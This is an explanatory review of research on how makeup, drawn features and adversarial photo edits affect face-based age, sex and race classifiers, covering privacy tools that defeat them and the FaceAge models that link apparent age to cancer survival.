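Researchers had measured the effect of cosmetics on such software long before age checks became common. *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms*, by Chen, Dantcheva and Ross, used pictures from online makeup tutorials in which 30 men made themselves look like women and 32 women made themselves look like men. Its "gender spoofing index", which resembles the later flip rate, is the share of faces whose predicted sex changed with makeup, among those whose sex the software first identified correctly. For a commercial program, the index was 95% for the men, based on only 41 pictures, and 61% for the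 women.

The researchers' evidence on age is less clear. In one test, they compared pictures of 53 women, whom they judged to be over 30, before and after makeup meant to make them look younger. The software's age estimate fell for 57% of the women, and by at least five years for 32%. The researchers didn't know the women's true ages, so they could measure only how much the estimates changed.

The average change in estimated age, ignoring direction, was 7.67 years. The study compares this with the software's average error of 5.84 years on 10,000 other photographs. (Gavas and colleagues mistakenly report the 5.84 as a result of makeup.) The comparison is weak because two estimates of the same face can differ by more than the average error of either. Another part of the study provides a better baseline. There, pairs of pictures of the same young woman differed more in estimated age when only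 one showed makeup than when both or neither did.

Makeup meant for women over 30 is also a poor guide to the effect of makeup on children, because full makeup tends to make younger women look older to other people, by 1.4 years at age 20 according to PsyPost's *facemasks and makeup result in overestimation of age of young adult women*. The effect of each product seems to vary with the software, too. In the 2014 study, lipstick changed the estimates less than eye makeup did. On the children's faces, lipstick had the larger effect overall, but eye makeup changed MiVOLO's and ViT-Age's estimates more on the UTKFace pictures.

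### Differences by race and sex

Sarridis and colleagues also compared children by race, using the FairFace pictures and averaging over the seven models. Stubble flipped the result for 24.0% of Indian children, 23.7% of Black children and 13.9% of East Asian children, with the other four groups in between. With lipstick, the rates ranged from 11.4% for Black children to 6.1% for East Asian children.

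The paper describes Indian, Black and Middle Eastern children as consistently more affected than the rest. This is a little too strong, because white children had a higher flip rate than Indian children for both lipstick (10.4% against 10.1%) and the moustache (2.4% against 2.2%). The paper gives no error margins for the group results. The margins in the main results imply about 1,300 children in this set, or fewer than 200 per racial group on average. At a flip rate of 20%, the margin for a single model would be about six percentage points either way. Averaging seven models narrows it, but less than testing seven times as many children would. The ten-point gap between Indian and East Asian children is probably real, but the order of the groups in the middle could easily change with another sample.

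Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four drawings, but the gaps for the moustache (2.0% against 1.9%) and stubble (19.2% against 17.9%) are too small to mean much. The gaps are clearer for eye makeup (4.8% against 2.4%) and lipstick (10.2% against 7.8%). One plausible reason is that the training pictures contained many women but few men wearing makeup, so the models learned to connect makeup with adulthood mainly on female faces.

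Earlier work found similar racial differences with a quite different kind of change. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, argue that a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still be easier to attack in one of them. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer for the face x. For a group P and a perturbation size τ, their measure of unequal robustness is

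gap = |share of P with d(x) > τ − share of everyone else with d(x) > τ|

where both shares cover only faces that the model classifies correctly. In their illustration, a model classifies every example correctly, but a small change is enough to fool it on 70% of one group and 30% of the other.

Nanda and colleagues trained several networks to sort the UTKFace pictures into five age groups. Across all the networks, changing the predicted group tended to take smaller perturbations for Black people's faces and larger ones for Asian people's. On Adience, they found hardly any difference between the sexes. They couldn't compute d(x), the distance from an image to the decision boundary, exactly for a neural network, so they mostly estimated it from the size of successful attacks. On a simpler model, where d(x) can be computed exactly, these estimates got the direction of the gap right in 125 of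 151 groupings.

The two studies used different changes and mostly different networks, so their rough agreement suggests that some groups' estimates start closer to a threshold. Comparing the unedited estimates for each racial group would be an easy way to check this for the drawings, but Sarridis and colleagues don't report them. If this is the reason, equalising the average error between groups might not help. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found that making a model fairer can make it easier to attack, and gives distance from the decision boundary as a key explanation.

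### Retraining with a few altered pictures

Retraining a whole network takes a lot of computation, so Sarridis and colleagues tried a repair that needs less. They left each network's features unchanged and trained a small two-layer classifier on them to decide whether a person is under 13. The training pictures came from FairFace. For every hundred pictures of children under 13, they included one, five or ten with the drawings added. They then measured the share of test children the classifier classified correctly under each of the four drawings and reported the lowest share.

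With one altered picture per hundred, ordinary training gave a worst-case accuracy of 59.2% on MiVOLO's features. BPA, the best of the four special training methods, raised this to 93.0%, and stubble then changed the classification of only 3.7% of the children. At this setting, BPA gave the highest worst-case accuracy for all seven networks, ranging from 89.2% to 95.6%.

Seo, Lee and Han (2021) introduced BPA in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*. The method first trains an ordinary model, then groups the training pictures in each class by the similarity of their features. Nobody has to tell it which pictures contain stubble. It then trains a new model in which each picture counts according to the weight of its group:

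weight of group k = (average loss in group k) / (number of pictures in group k)

The loss measures how badly the model does on a picture. Suppose that a group of 100 children with drawn stubble has an average loss of 2, and a group of 10,000 ordinary children has an average loss of 0.1. Dividing loss by group size gives weights of 0.02 and 0.00001, so each child with stubble counts 2,000 times as much. The model can then no longer do well overall while getting the rare cases wrong. In the original tests on celebrity photographs, BPA raised a classifier's accuracy at judging whether people looked young from 53% to 74% in the group where it did worst.

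A small classifier can help only if the frozen features contain better evidence of age than the fake beard. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give some reason to expect that they do in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy fell to 38.4% on birds with the wrong background, but rose to 94% when the background was plain grey. The network had learned what the birds looked like but was giving the background too much weight. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) are less optimistic in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that retraining a model's last layer can improve its accuracy on the group it classifies worst and still leave it susceptible to the misleading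 cue.

The rise from 59.2% to 93.0% is between two retrained classifiers. MiVOLO's worst-case accuracy on the FairFace children was 29.8%, so ordinary retraining had already roughly doubled it. Part of that gain may be unrelated to the drawings, because the new classifier was trained on the same collection the test pictures came from and only had to classify faces against one threshold. The published results don't include a classifier trained without altered pictures, which would have shown how much those pictures contributed.

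BPA's advantage also shrinks when there are more altered pictures. With ten altered pictures per hundred, ordinary training reached 81.4% on MiVOLO's features and 97.9% on LLaVA-1.6's, beating BPA on the latter. Since a program makes the drawings, a developer could add them to every picture with almost no effort. A method that needs very few examples would be more useful with photographs of children wearing real disguises, which are much harder to collect.

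### What the new classifier may have learned

The training and test pictures contain the same four drawings, made by the same program, so the classifier may have learned to disregard only these particular shapes, or it may disregard stubble and lipstick in general. Sarridis and colleagues didn't train on three of the drawings and test on the fourth, or test the repaired classifiers on the generated beards they had already made. They name photographs of physically applied makeup as an important next step.

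A more serious problem is that only underage faces had drawings in the training set. The easiest rule for the classifier to learn may be the opposite shortcut, that a drawn-on face belongs to a child. The test couldn't detect this because it too contained only underage faces, so a classifier that called everyone underage would score 100%. A product that treated drawn-on faces as children's might refuse a 16-year-old for wearing lipstick.

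Training a classifier to rely less on one misleading cue can also leave its reliance on others unchanged or increase it. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studied image classifiers that had learned to associate watermarks with cardboard boxes. Adding watermarks to the training pictures reduced the accuracy lost to a watermark from 25.4 to 5.8 percentage points, but the classifiers relied on texture and background about as much as before. In another test, classifiers had to recognise types of car and could use either the background or a nearby object as a shortcut. When the researchers labelled only the backgrounds, GroupDRO, a method Sarridis and colleagues also tried, reduced the accuracy lost to an unusual background from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the loss from an unusual object rose from 11.3 to 26.9 points.

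The equivalent in an age check would be a model that stops using stubble as a cue and relies more on glasses or grey hair. Adding glasses and grey hair to the test pictures would reveal this. Drawing the same stubble and lipstick on 14- to 20-year-olds, whose photographs are already in the UTKFace test set, would also show whether the repaired classifiers estimate age from the face or only detect the drawing.

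## Changing a photograph to mislead sex, age and race classifiers

Misleading a face-based predictor can also protect the person pictured. Anyone who collects photographs from social media or runs a face recognition database can use software to list the apparent sex, age and race of everyone pictured without asking them. Researchers have built tools that alter photographs to make these predictions wrong. Some can change the predicted sex from female to male while face recognition software still identifies the same woman. The changes often work on classifiers not used to train the tool, but they seem to work much less well against someone who knows about the tool and adapts to it.

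### Early tests on forty attributes

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, trained 40 networks on CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. Each network classified faces by one yes-or-no attribute, such as being male, being young or having a big nose. The researchers then looked for small changes to 1,000 of the photographs that would reverse each classification, using the network's gradient as in the attack on body mass index. A change counted only if the altered photograph scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original.

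The attack reversed about 37% of the networks' correct answers. It could reverse "young" and "big nose" for most photographs, but "wavy hair" and "wearing necklace" for none. Small changes also corrected about 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the networks' ordinary mistakes were very close to the decision threshold. Longer training made the networks more accurate but barely harder to attack.

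Some of the apparent resistance was due to a weak attack, which computed the gradient once and followed it in a straight line. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, recalculated the gradient after every small step and reversed 59.7% of the correct answers on the same kind of network. They also reversed 73.8% of the correct answers from a single network that judged all 40 attributes at once, even though its error rate was slightly lower (9.06% against 9.20%).

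Changes meant to reverse the prediction for one attribute rarely affected the separate networks for other attributes, unless the attributes were related. For example, 26% of the changes that reversed the "goatee" prediction also reversed "no beard". Side effects were more common in the combined network, where changes aimed at "young" also reversed "attractive" more than half the time. A tool that hides someone's age may therefore alter other predictions about them.

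### Keeping the face recognisable

A privacy tool for a face recognition database has to mislead classifiers its makers have never seen, while still letting the database recognise people. In *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017) trained a network to do this with classifiers that predict sex. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. While rebuilding the picture, it mixes in information from a prototype, the average of all the male or all the female faces in the training set.

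The training has three loss terms. The first penalises differences between the rebuilt picture and the original, and the researchers used it in a preliminary stage. They then attached a sex classifier and a face matcher, which is software that judges whether two pictures show the same person, and trained the autoencoder on the other two terms:

sex loss = S(y, f(x_same)) + S(1 − y, f(x_opposite))

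matching loss = ‖R(x_same) − R(x)‖²

x is the original picture, x_same is the version rebuilt with the prototype of the person's own sex, and x_opposite is the version rebuilt with the prototype of the other sex. The label y is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, f is the classifier's estimated probability that the face is male, and R is the list of features that the matcher computes. S is a penalty that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the wanted answer. The sex loss is lowest when the classifier is right on x_same and wrong on x_opposite. Without this pairing, the autoencoder learned changes that fooled only the classifier it trained with.

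The researchers discarded that classifier and matcher after training and tested x_opposite on a commercial sex classifier, a commercial matcher and a research program called IntraFace. In the table, a match is correct if the matcher accepts two pictures of the same person when set to accept 1% of pairs showing different people.

| Photographs | IntraFace errors, before and after | Commercial classifier errors, before and after | Correct matches, before and after |
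|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 19.7% → 39.3% | 2.2% → 13.6% | not tested |
| MUCT | 8.0% → 39.2% | 5.1% → 25.4% | 99.9% → 98.4% |
| LFW | 33.4% → 72.5% | 2.8% → 18.8% | 90.3% → 83.5% |
| AR-face | 16.9% → 53.8% | 9.3% → 26.9% | 95.0% → 90.8% |

The changes clearly carried over to unseen classifiers, although the commercial one still classified at least 73% of the altered faces correctly. Mirjalili and colleagues say matching was not substantially affected, which is a little generous. On LFW, the share of missed matches rose from 9.7% to 16.6%, which a database operator would probably notice. An older method, which blends each face with one of the opposite sex, raised the commercial classifier's error rate to between 41% and 54% but harmed matching far more.

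### PrivacyNet

Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2020), in *PrivacyNet*, extended the idea to sex, race and age, and let the user choose which of them to hide. The system has four networks. A generator G receives a photograph x and a set of target labels v, such as "male, over 45", and produces an altered picture. A discriminator judges whether a picture is real or generated, an attribute classifier D estimates the labels, and a face matcher computes features R as before. The generator learns to reduce a weighted sum of four losses:

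total loss = realism loss + 4 × attribute loss + 4 × matching loss + 4 × reconstruction loss

The realism loss is low when the discriminator takes the altered picture for a real one. The other three are averages over the training pictures:

attribute loss = average of −log D(v | G(x, v))

matching loss = average of ‖R(x) − R(G(x, v))‖²

reconstruction loss = average of Σ |x − G(G(x, v), v₀)|

The attribute loss pushes the classifier's output towards the false labels in v, and the matching loss keeps the matcher's features for the altered picture close to those for the original. The reconstruction loss measures how closely the generator can recover the original from the altered picture, given the true labels v₀. This discourages the generator from changing more of the face than the labels require.

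The training set combined about 150,000 photographs from CelebA, whose subjects are mostly white, with about 45,500 from MORPH, whose subjects are mostly of African descent. The researchers tested on photographs of other people from these two collections and on three other collections, MUCT, RaFD and UTKFace. They did not use any of the tested classifiers or matchers in training.

The results for sex and race are equal error rates. For sex, this is the error rate when the software is set to mistake men for women as often as women for men. It rose to between 20% and 40% for a commercial sex classifier and above 60% for two research programs. For a commercial race classifier, the equal error rate rose from about 1% to about 20% on two collections and 10% on two others. When the target age was over 45, a commercial age estimator was off by about 15 years on four collections and 20 on RaFD. A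 target age of 31 to 45 had hardly any effect.

The age estimates were off by about five years even when the tool was supposed to leave age unchanged. Three of the collections have no recorded ages, so for those the researchers compared the estimates for the altered and unaltered photographs. In those three, the five-year difference must be a side effect of editing the face for sex or race. These edits serve as a control, and they suggest that the 15-year figure includes some general disturbance from editing as well as the intended ageing.

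Three face matchers that weren't used in training recognised the altered faces nearly as well as the originals. A version trained without the matching loss misled the sex classifiers more but made recognition much worse, so the two goals conflict.

These results matter for reliability as well as privacy, because they show that a face match doesn't mean an attribute estimate is correct. An altered selfie could plausibly pass the driving-licence check of the insurance tool Chronos and still lead to a wrong estimate of age or sex.

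### Reaching classifiers nobody trained against

An earlier method by two of the same researchers searched for a perturbation against one particular sex classifier, and the results didn't carry over to others. *Gender Privacy*, a 2018 paper on combining several semi-adversarial networks, points out that such tools are limited because, if a person can still see the sex of an altered face, some classifier could in principle detect it too. Rot, Križaj and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments*, respond to this kind of problem by generating realistic faces in which the sex itself is obscured.

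But most people who share photographs want to look like themselves. In *Invisible-Face*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) accept that friends will still see a person's sex and try only to stop software from listing it on a large scale. Their tool finds a small rectangle of the face that contains most of the information about the chosen attributes, then changes pixel values inside it by at most 8 grey levels. It averages gradients over slightly different versions of the picture and over the attributes, so that the changes depend less on the details of one network and are more likely to work on others. It takes about 1.5 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

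The researchers count a success only if the software gets sex, age and race all wrong at once. They used one of six networks to make changes to photographs, then tested those changes on the other five. The success rate fell by 17.2% on average, compared with more than 50% for the other perturbation methods they tried. A tool's designers can therefore do a great deal to make its changes work on unfamiliar networks.

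They also tested about 6,000 photographs on four commercial services, Baidu Brain, Tencent Cloud, Aliyun and Face++, with sex, age and facial expression as the attributes. They call the success rate moderate, though it was the highest of any perturbation-based privacy tool in the comparison. Their combined score gives an idea of its size:

combined score = 2 / (1/success rate + 1/naturalness)

The score was between 0.59 and 0.66, depending on the service. Naturalness can't exceed 1, so the success rate must have been at least 42% on the lowest-scoring service and 49% on the highest. The services may have misjudged some of those photographs even without the changes. An image generator that redraws the face misled the services more often, but tools of that type altered the pictures so much that most volunteers thought the results unsuitable for social media.

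Yang and colleagues report no test with a face matcher, so it is unclear how well recognition software can identify the people in their altered pictures. They did test whether eight recent tools for hiding a person's identity also hide facial attributes, and the tools did so less than 3% of the time.

### When the other side adapts

The owner of a classifier can respond to any of these tools by retraining the classifier on altered pictures. Anyone who can run the tool on labelled photographs can make as many training examples as they like. Terhörst, Huber and colleagues therefore propose testing privacy tools against an opponent who knows how the tool works and adapts to it, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

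Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2024), in *Facial soft-biometrics obfuscation through adversarial attacks*, tested ways an opponent could defend a classifier against altered photographs. They tried adversarial training and two kinds of autoencoder that clean a picture before classification. All three partly undid the protection the alterations provided but substantially reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs, and the researchers conclude that defending isn't worthwhile for the opponent. That conclusion assumes one classifier for every picture. An opponent who can detect altered pictures could send only those to the retrained classifier and keep the original for the rest.

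Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022), in *PrivacyProber*, studied how to detect altered pictures and recover the information they hide. They recovered a considerable amount of the suppressed information from every tool they tested, though some tools resisted recovery much better than others. Yang and colleagues tried several of the same recovery methods on Invisible-Face. The most effective, inpainting, fills in parts of a picture from their surroundings, and it reduced the tool's success rate to 69.7%. Software trained on pairs of altered and original pictures to remove the changes reduced the rate by only about 10%. These results are fairly good for the tool, but the researchers don't report retraining the attribute classifier.

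If an attribute has only two classes, the opponent may not need to retrain the classifier. IntraFace misjudged the sex of 72.5% of the LFW faces altered by the semi-adversarial network. Someone who knew that those pictures were altered could reverse every answer and be wrong only 27.5% of the time, which is better than IntraFace's 33.4% on the originals. Always guessing "man" would be wrong about 25% of the time, since about three-quarters of the people in LFW are men. The best protection is an error rate near that of random guessing, because a higher one gives information away. *InfoScrub* (Wang, 2021) aims for this by searching between the original picture and one with the attribute reversed for a version that leaves the classifier as uncertain as possible.

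Keeping a face recognisable can also reveal the person's attributes, because faces that a matcher finds similar usually belong to people of the same sex and similar background. Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021), in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, used this to attack systems that store protected lists of face features instead of photographs. They compared a protected list with a small database of people whose attributes were known, found the closest matches and assumed that the unknown person shared their attributes. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) went further and regenerated faces from protected features, and attributes such as age and sex were still visible in them.

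The same approach should work on PrivacyNet's pictures, although nobody seems to have tried it. PrivacyNet is designed to keep the matcher's features close to those of the original face, so an opponent could look up the closest matches instead of using the attribute classifier. If the database contains an unaltered photograph of the same person, the opponent can use that one.

### Wrong answers and wrong categories

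In all these experiments, an error means that the software disagrees with a label, and the labels vary in quality. Age has a true value, which a birth certificate records, while "Attractive", one of the 40 attributes in CelebA, is an opinion. Sex and race labels are harder to judge, because a label can match the official record, or what an observer sees, and still not match how the person identifies.

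In footnotes to the PrivacyNet paper, Mirjalili and colleagues note that biometric research uses "sex" and "gender" interchangeably, although sex is biological and gender is social, and that people may recognise more than the two classes in the data. For race, they included only white people and people of African descent. Where a collection had no race labels, they took a first estimate from commercial software and corrected it by looking at the photographs. They used the same software to measure race errors, so its error of about 1% on unaltered pictures partly reflects agreement with labels based on its own estimates.

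Better resistance to attack wouldn't solve this problem. If a classifier labels a trans woman as male, as her old records do, and no perturbation can change its answer, it would score perfectly for accuracy and resistance but still misdescribe her. An alteration that reversed her label would count as a successful attack in these experiments, although the new label would fit her better. A two-class system would give a non-binary person a wrong answer however well it was trained.

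## Face photographs as a marker of biological age and cancer survival

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston, use software to estimate a cancer patient's age from a photograph, then subtract the age in the patient's records. They treat the difference as a sign of health, whereas in an age check it would count as an error. Across tens of thousands of patients, those who looked old for their age tended to die sooner. The link is modest, though, and changing only the photograph can shift one person's result by several years.

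### Two models and one subtraction

Dennis Bontempi and colleagues published the first model, FaceAge, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in 2025. Biometric Update's *FaceAge biometric tool assesses how old you look* reports that they trained it on 56,304 people from IMDb-Wiki, a collection of celebrity photographs, and first checked it on 2,547 people from UTKFace. All were aged 60 or over and presumed healthy. The team then applied FaceAge to 6,196 cancer patients at two institutions, one on each side of the Atlantic, according to *FaceAge*, a page by Mass General Brigham's AIM program. For each patient they computed

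face-age gap = age estimated from the face − age in the records

The average gap was 4.79 years, according to the review *Skin aging*, but cancer may not explain all of it. Actors probably look younger in published photographs than other people their age, so a model trained on those photographs could overestimate the age of a healthy person in a plain hospital picture.

*Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)* (Haugg, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that learned from far more data. Training began with 40.6 million unlabelled pictures of about two million people. A program cut each picture into 49 squares and hid three-quarters of them, and the network learned to fill in the missing parts. The researchers then made two models from this network. FAHR-FaceAge learned to estimate age from 749,935 public photographs.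 FAHR-FaceSurvival, which doesn't estimate age, learned from photographs of 34,389 patients at Harvard-affiliated radiotherapy clinics. The researchers trained it on pairs of patients, penalising it when it gave the lower risk score to the one who died sooner.

On APPA-REAL, a public collection showing mostly ordinary people, FAHR-FaceAge had a mean absolute error of 5.1 years. That error doesn't disappear when the person in the picture is a patient, so the gap is a mixture:

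face-age gap = real difference in ageing + the model's usual error for that face + the effect of that photograph

Only the first part concerns health, and a single photograph is not enough to separate it from the other two. If the errors on healthy people follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average error of 5.1 years implies a standard deviation of 6.4 years, and the model would overestimate the age of about 22% of healthy people by at least five years. Among the 38,211 Harvard patients on whom Haugg and colleagues tested the model, the share was 33.0%. A five-year gap seems to be more common in patients, but it is weak evidence that any one person is ill.

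The gaps between estimated and actual age range from −63.4 to +73.5 years, and the lowest estimated age was −1.7. Nobody looks 73 years older than they are, so the most extreme results must come from bad photographs, wrong records or model errors rather than biology.

### What the survival figures mean

Haugg and colleagues report an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.21 for Harvard patients with a gap of five years or more, compared with everyone else. The hazard is the rate at which patients who are still alive die at a given moment. The usual method, a Cox model, assumes that each characteristic multiplies this rate by a constant factor:

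hazard(t) = baseline hazard(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The x values are characteristics such as age, sex and the face-age gap, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio for a one-unit increase. A ratio of 1.21 means that the death rate is 21% higher at any time, not that life is 21% shorter. If 70% of the comparison group were alive after two years, the model would predict 65% survival (0.70^1.21) for otherwise similar patients with the larger gap.

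The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio is 1.17 to 1.26, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Before the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, the ratio was 1.53. More than half of the raw association (on the model's logarithmic scale) therefore reflected facts a doctor already has, such as the type of cancer and whether the treatment aims at a cure. For comparison, palliative treatment had an adjusted ratio of 3.42 relative to curative treatment.

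The adjustment didn't include performance status, a doctor's rating of how well a patient copes with daily life, or smoking, although smokers had larger gaps. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy* (Lee, Haugg and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for both. It applied the original FaceAge to 670 people aged 60 or over with early lung cancer, and each extra decade of face age was associated with a 39% higher death rate. Smoking and visible frailty therefore don't seem to explain the whole effect.

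A little algebra brings out the best result for the developers. A model that contains both age and the gap can be rearranged:

β_age × age + β_gap × (face age − age) = (β_age − β_gap) × age + β_gap × face age

If age and the gap (face age minus actual age) have equal coefficients, actual age cancels out and only face age remains. In the large Harvard group, a decade of age and a decade of gap had the same adjusted hazard ratio, 1.14, so actual age added almost nothing once face age was in the model. Lee and colleagues found nearly equal ratios, 1.45 for age and 1.39 for the gap.

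It is unclear whether face age should be called "biological age". Lee and colleagues also computed a "lung age" from a breathing test, and its correlation with face age was just 0.07. Lung age was equally unrelated to the patients' true age, so it may be the poorer measure of the two, at least in people with lung disease. But because the two measures hardly agree, they can't both represent the age of the whole body.

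### Ranking patients by risk

A hazard ratio compares groups. The C-index measures how well a score puts individual patients in order:

C-index = (pairs in which the patient with the higher score died first) / (all pairs with a known order of death)

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the Harvard patients, the face-age gap from FAHR-FaceAge scored 0.57, meaning it ranked 57 of 100 pairs of patients correctly, and the gap from the older FaceAge scored 0.52. FAHR-FaceSurvival scored 0.72 on 3,822 patients whose photographs the researchers had kept out of its training.

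The survival model, FAHR-FaceSurvival, has one advantage over the age gap because it can use age, a strong predictor of death, along with anything else in the picture associated with dying sooner. Subtracting the true age removes that predictor from the gap. The model's median score was 0.427 for patients whose cancer had spread and 0.244 for those whose cancer had not, but a doctor already knows whether the cancer has spread without a photograph. Patients with a score of at least 0.75 had 8.73 times the death rate of those below 0.25, or 3.22 times after adjustment. The paper's summary describes the 3.22 as a comparison of the highest and lowest quartiles, but the four bands have fixed limits and the top one contains only 9% of the patients.

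The test patients also came from the same clinics as the training patients, an academic centre and four community sites. If sicker people tend to go to one site, the model could identify them from a wall or a camera, just as the X-ray software learned to identify hospitals from a metal token. Haugg and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture influenced the model most. These were below the eyes and around the nose, which is reassuring, but the maps are averages over all the test patients and have only 49 cells each.

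The paper reports a higher median risk score for women (0.357) than for men (0.214), although men in the test group died at a higher rate. It doesn't explain this mismatch. Either someone swapped the two figures or the model overestimates the risk for women.

Haugg and colleagues write that both models generalise across racial groups, but for Black patients the adjusted hazard ratio for a gap of five years or more was 0.94, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.14. After adjustment, then, the gap had no measurable relation to their survival. Black people made up only 4.9% of the Harvard patients, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but a clinic would have no good reason to use the five-year cut-off for them.

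### The same cut-off at two hospitals

Haugg and colleagues repeated their analysis on 4,892 patients at Maastro, a radiotherapy clinic in Maastricht, the Netherlands. The patients there looked much older for their age.

| | Harvard | Maastro |
|---|---|---|
| Median age (years) | 64.1 | 66.0 |
| Median face-age gap (years) | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Gap of 5 years or more | 33.0% | 46.8% |
| Gap of 10 years or more | 17.1% | 22.5% |
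| Gap of −5 years or less | 24.3% | 8.4% |
| Adjusted hazard ratio per decade of gap | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Disease severity can't easily explain the difference. *FaceAge as a biomarker for prognosis and treatment stratification* (2025) found that patients with more advanced cancers tend to have larger gaps. The Maastro group excluded everyone with metastatic disease or palliative treatment, while 27% of the Harvard patients had metastases, so the Dutch patients should have looked younger for their age than the Harvard patients.

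Other differences between the patients may have contributed. Lung cancer was more than twice as common at Maastro (15% against 6.5%), which suggests more smokers. Maastro also had a higher share of men. The paper gives no figures on race for Maastro.

The photographs are at least as plausible a cause of the larger gaps at Maastro. A camera or lamp that deepens shadows could add a few years to everyone's estimated age, and the difference between the hospitals looks much like such a constant shift. Subtracting 3.3 years from every Maastro gap would lower the median to Harvard's and reduce the share of gaps of five years or more to roughly 30%, close to Harvard's. Photographing the same people with both hospitals' equipment would show how much of the difference comes from the photographs.

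A constant shift doesn't change the ranking of patients within one hospital, which is probably why the hazard ratios agree so well, but it does change who exceeds a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of five years, Maastro would flag 47% of patients and Harvard 33%, so moving from one hospital to the other could change a patient's label from "looks their age" to "looks old".

The survival score has a related problem. Haugg and colleagues rescaled it separately for each group of patients, with r as the model's raw output:

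score = (r − lowest r in the group) / (highest r in the group − lowest r in the group)

A score of 0.5 can therefore stand for different raw outputs at Harvard and Maastro. One odd photograph that produced a new highest value would lower almost everybody else's score. The developers would have to set fixed end points for the scale before a clinic could score a new patient.

### Two photographs of the same person

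To test whether FAHR-FaceAge is robust, Haugg and colleagues compared its estimates for pairs of pictures of the same person. The surgery pictures came from the web, the makeup pictures showed 26 women, and the other pairs came from a collection of 200 people photographed under controlled conditions. All figures except the number of pairs are in years.

| Difference between the photographs | Pairs | Mean change | Standard deviation | Mean absolute change |
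|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrow correction | 126 | +0.29 | 6.30 | 4.62 |
| Eyelid correction | 130 | −0.45 | 5.85 | 4.26 |
| Facelift | 96 | −0.40 | 5.64 | 4.53 |
| Facial bone correction | 105 | +1.03 | 6.16 | 4.63 |
| Nose correction | 174 | +1.11 | 4.21 | 3.13 |
| Makeup | 26 | +1.09 | 6.31 | 4.37 |
| Head turned 22.5° left | 200 | +0.25 | 1.49 | 1.12 |
| Head turned 22.5° right | 200 | +0.55 | 1.65 | 1.17 |
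| Smile | 200 | +0.79 | 3.68 | 2.19 |
| Lighting | 181 | +0.55 | 3.77 | 2.35 |

The researchers report a statistically significant change only for nose correction and conclude that the FAHR-Face models are "robust to common image variations". The mean change is a poor basis for that conclusion because rises and falls cancel out, as they seem to have with simulated makeup. After a facelift, the mean estimate fell by 0.40 years, but the typical estimate moved up or down by 4.53 years. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 38% of these people's estimates moved by five years or more, which is the gap Haugg and colleagues use to identify patients who look old.

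Significance also depends on the number of pairs. Makeup raised the mean estimate by 1.09 years and nose correction by 1.11. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs, was 1.24 years for makeup and 0.32 for nose correction. The makeup result is therefore compatible with effects ranging from a fall of 1.5 years to a rise of 3.6. A test with 26 women could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter.

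Some of the other "non-significant" results are puzzling. By the same calculation, the mean change is 4.7 times its uncertainty for a head turned to the right and 3.0 times for a smile. An ordinary paired t-test would call both significant. Haugg and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works with ranks and can give a different answer when a few large changes produce most of the mean, but a disagreement this wide is surprising. A mean change of half a year hardly matters in practice, though, and the scatter, which tests of the mean don't measure, matters more.

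The pictures in the surgery pairs were collected from the web and also differ in lighting, camera and makeup, so surgery does not explain all of the scatter. Haugg and colleagues had no comparison pairs from similar sources without an operation in between. The large absolute changes may mostly show how much estimates can differ between two everyday photographs of the same person, which would be a problem for a tool that might one day work from selfies. Turning the head by 22.5° had little effect, but Haugg and colleagues tested no larger angle.

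The paper reports paired tests only for FAHR-FaceAge, not for FAHR-FaceSurvival, the model with the stronger results. It also doesn't give the number of people who crossed the five-year line when the picture changed, although a changed decision matters more to a patient than a mean shift. Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) reports that the developers are still working on how the software performs on people who wear makeup or have had plastic surgery, and on different skin types.

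### Measuring how fast a face ages

Two photographs of the same patient can also serve as a measurement. In April 2026 the Boston team published a study of what they call the Face Aging Rate:

Face Aging Rate = (second face age − first face age) / years between the photographs

Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool that Estimates Biological Age from Face Photos* reports that the study covered 2,279 patients (2,276 according to Harvard Gazette) who had at least two courses of radiotherapy between 2012 and 2023 and were photographed at each. The median rate of facial ageing was 40% faster than chronological ageing, and faster ageing was associated with shorter survival. The ASCO Post's *Tracking Biological Age Changes Gives Insights Into Cancer Prognosis* lists the adjusted hazard ratios, and Harvard Gazette gives the median survival times.

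| Time between photographs | Hazard ratio for faster ageing (95% interval) | Median survival, fastest ageing | Median survival, slowing ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 365 days | 1.25 (1.03–1.51) | 4.1 months | 6.5 months |
| 366 to 730 days | 1.37 (1.00–1.86) | 6.4 months | 12.5 months |
| 731 to 1,460 days | 1.65 (1.22–2.22) | 15.2 months | 36.5 months |

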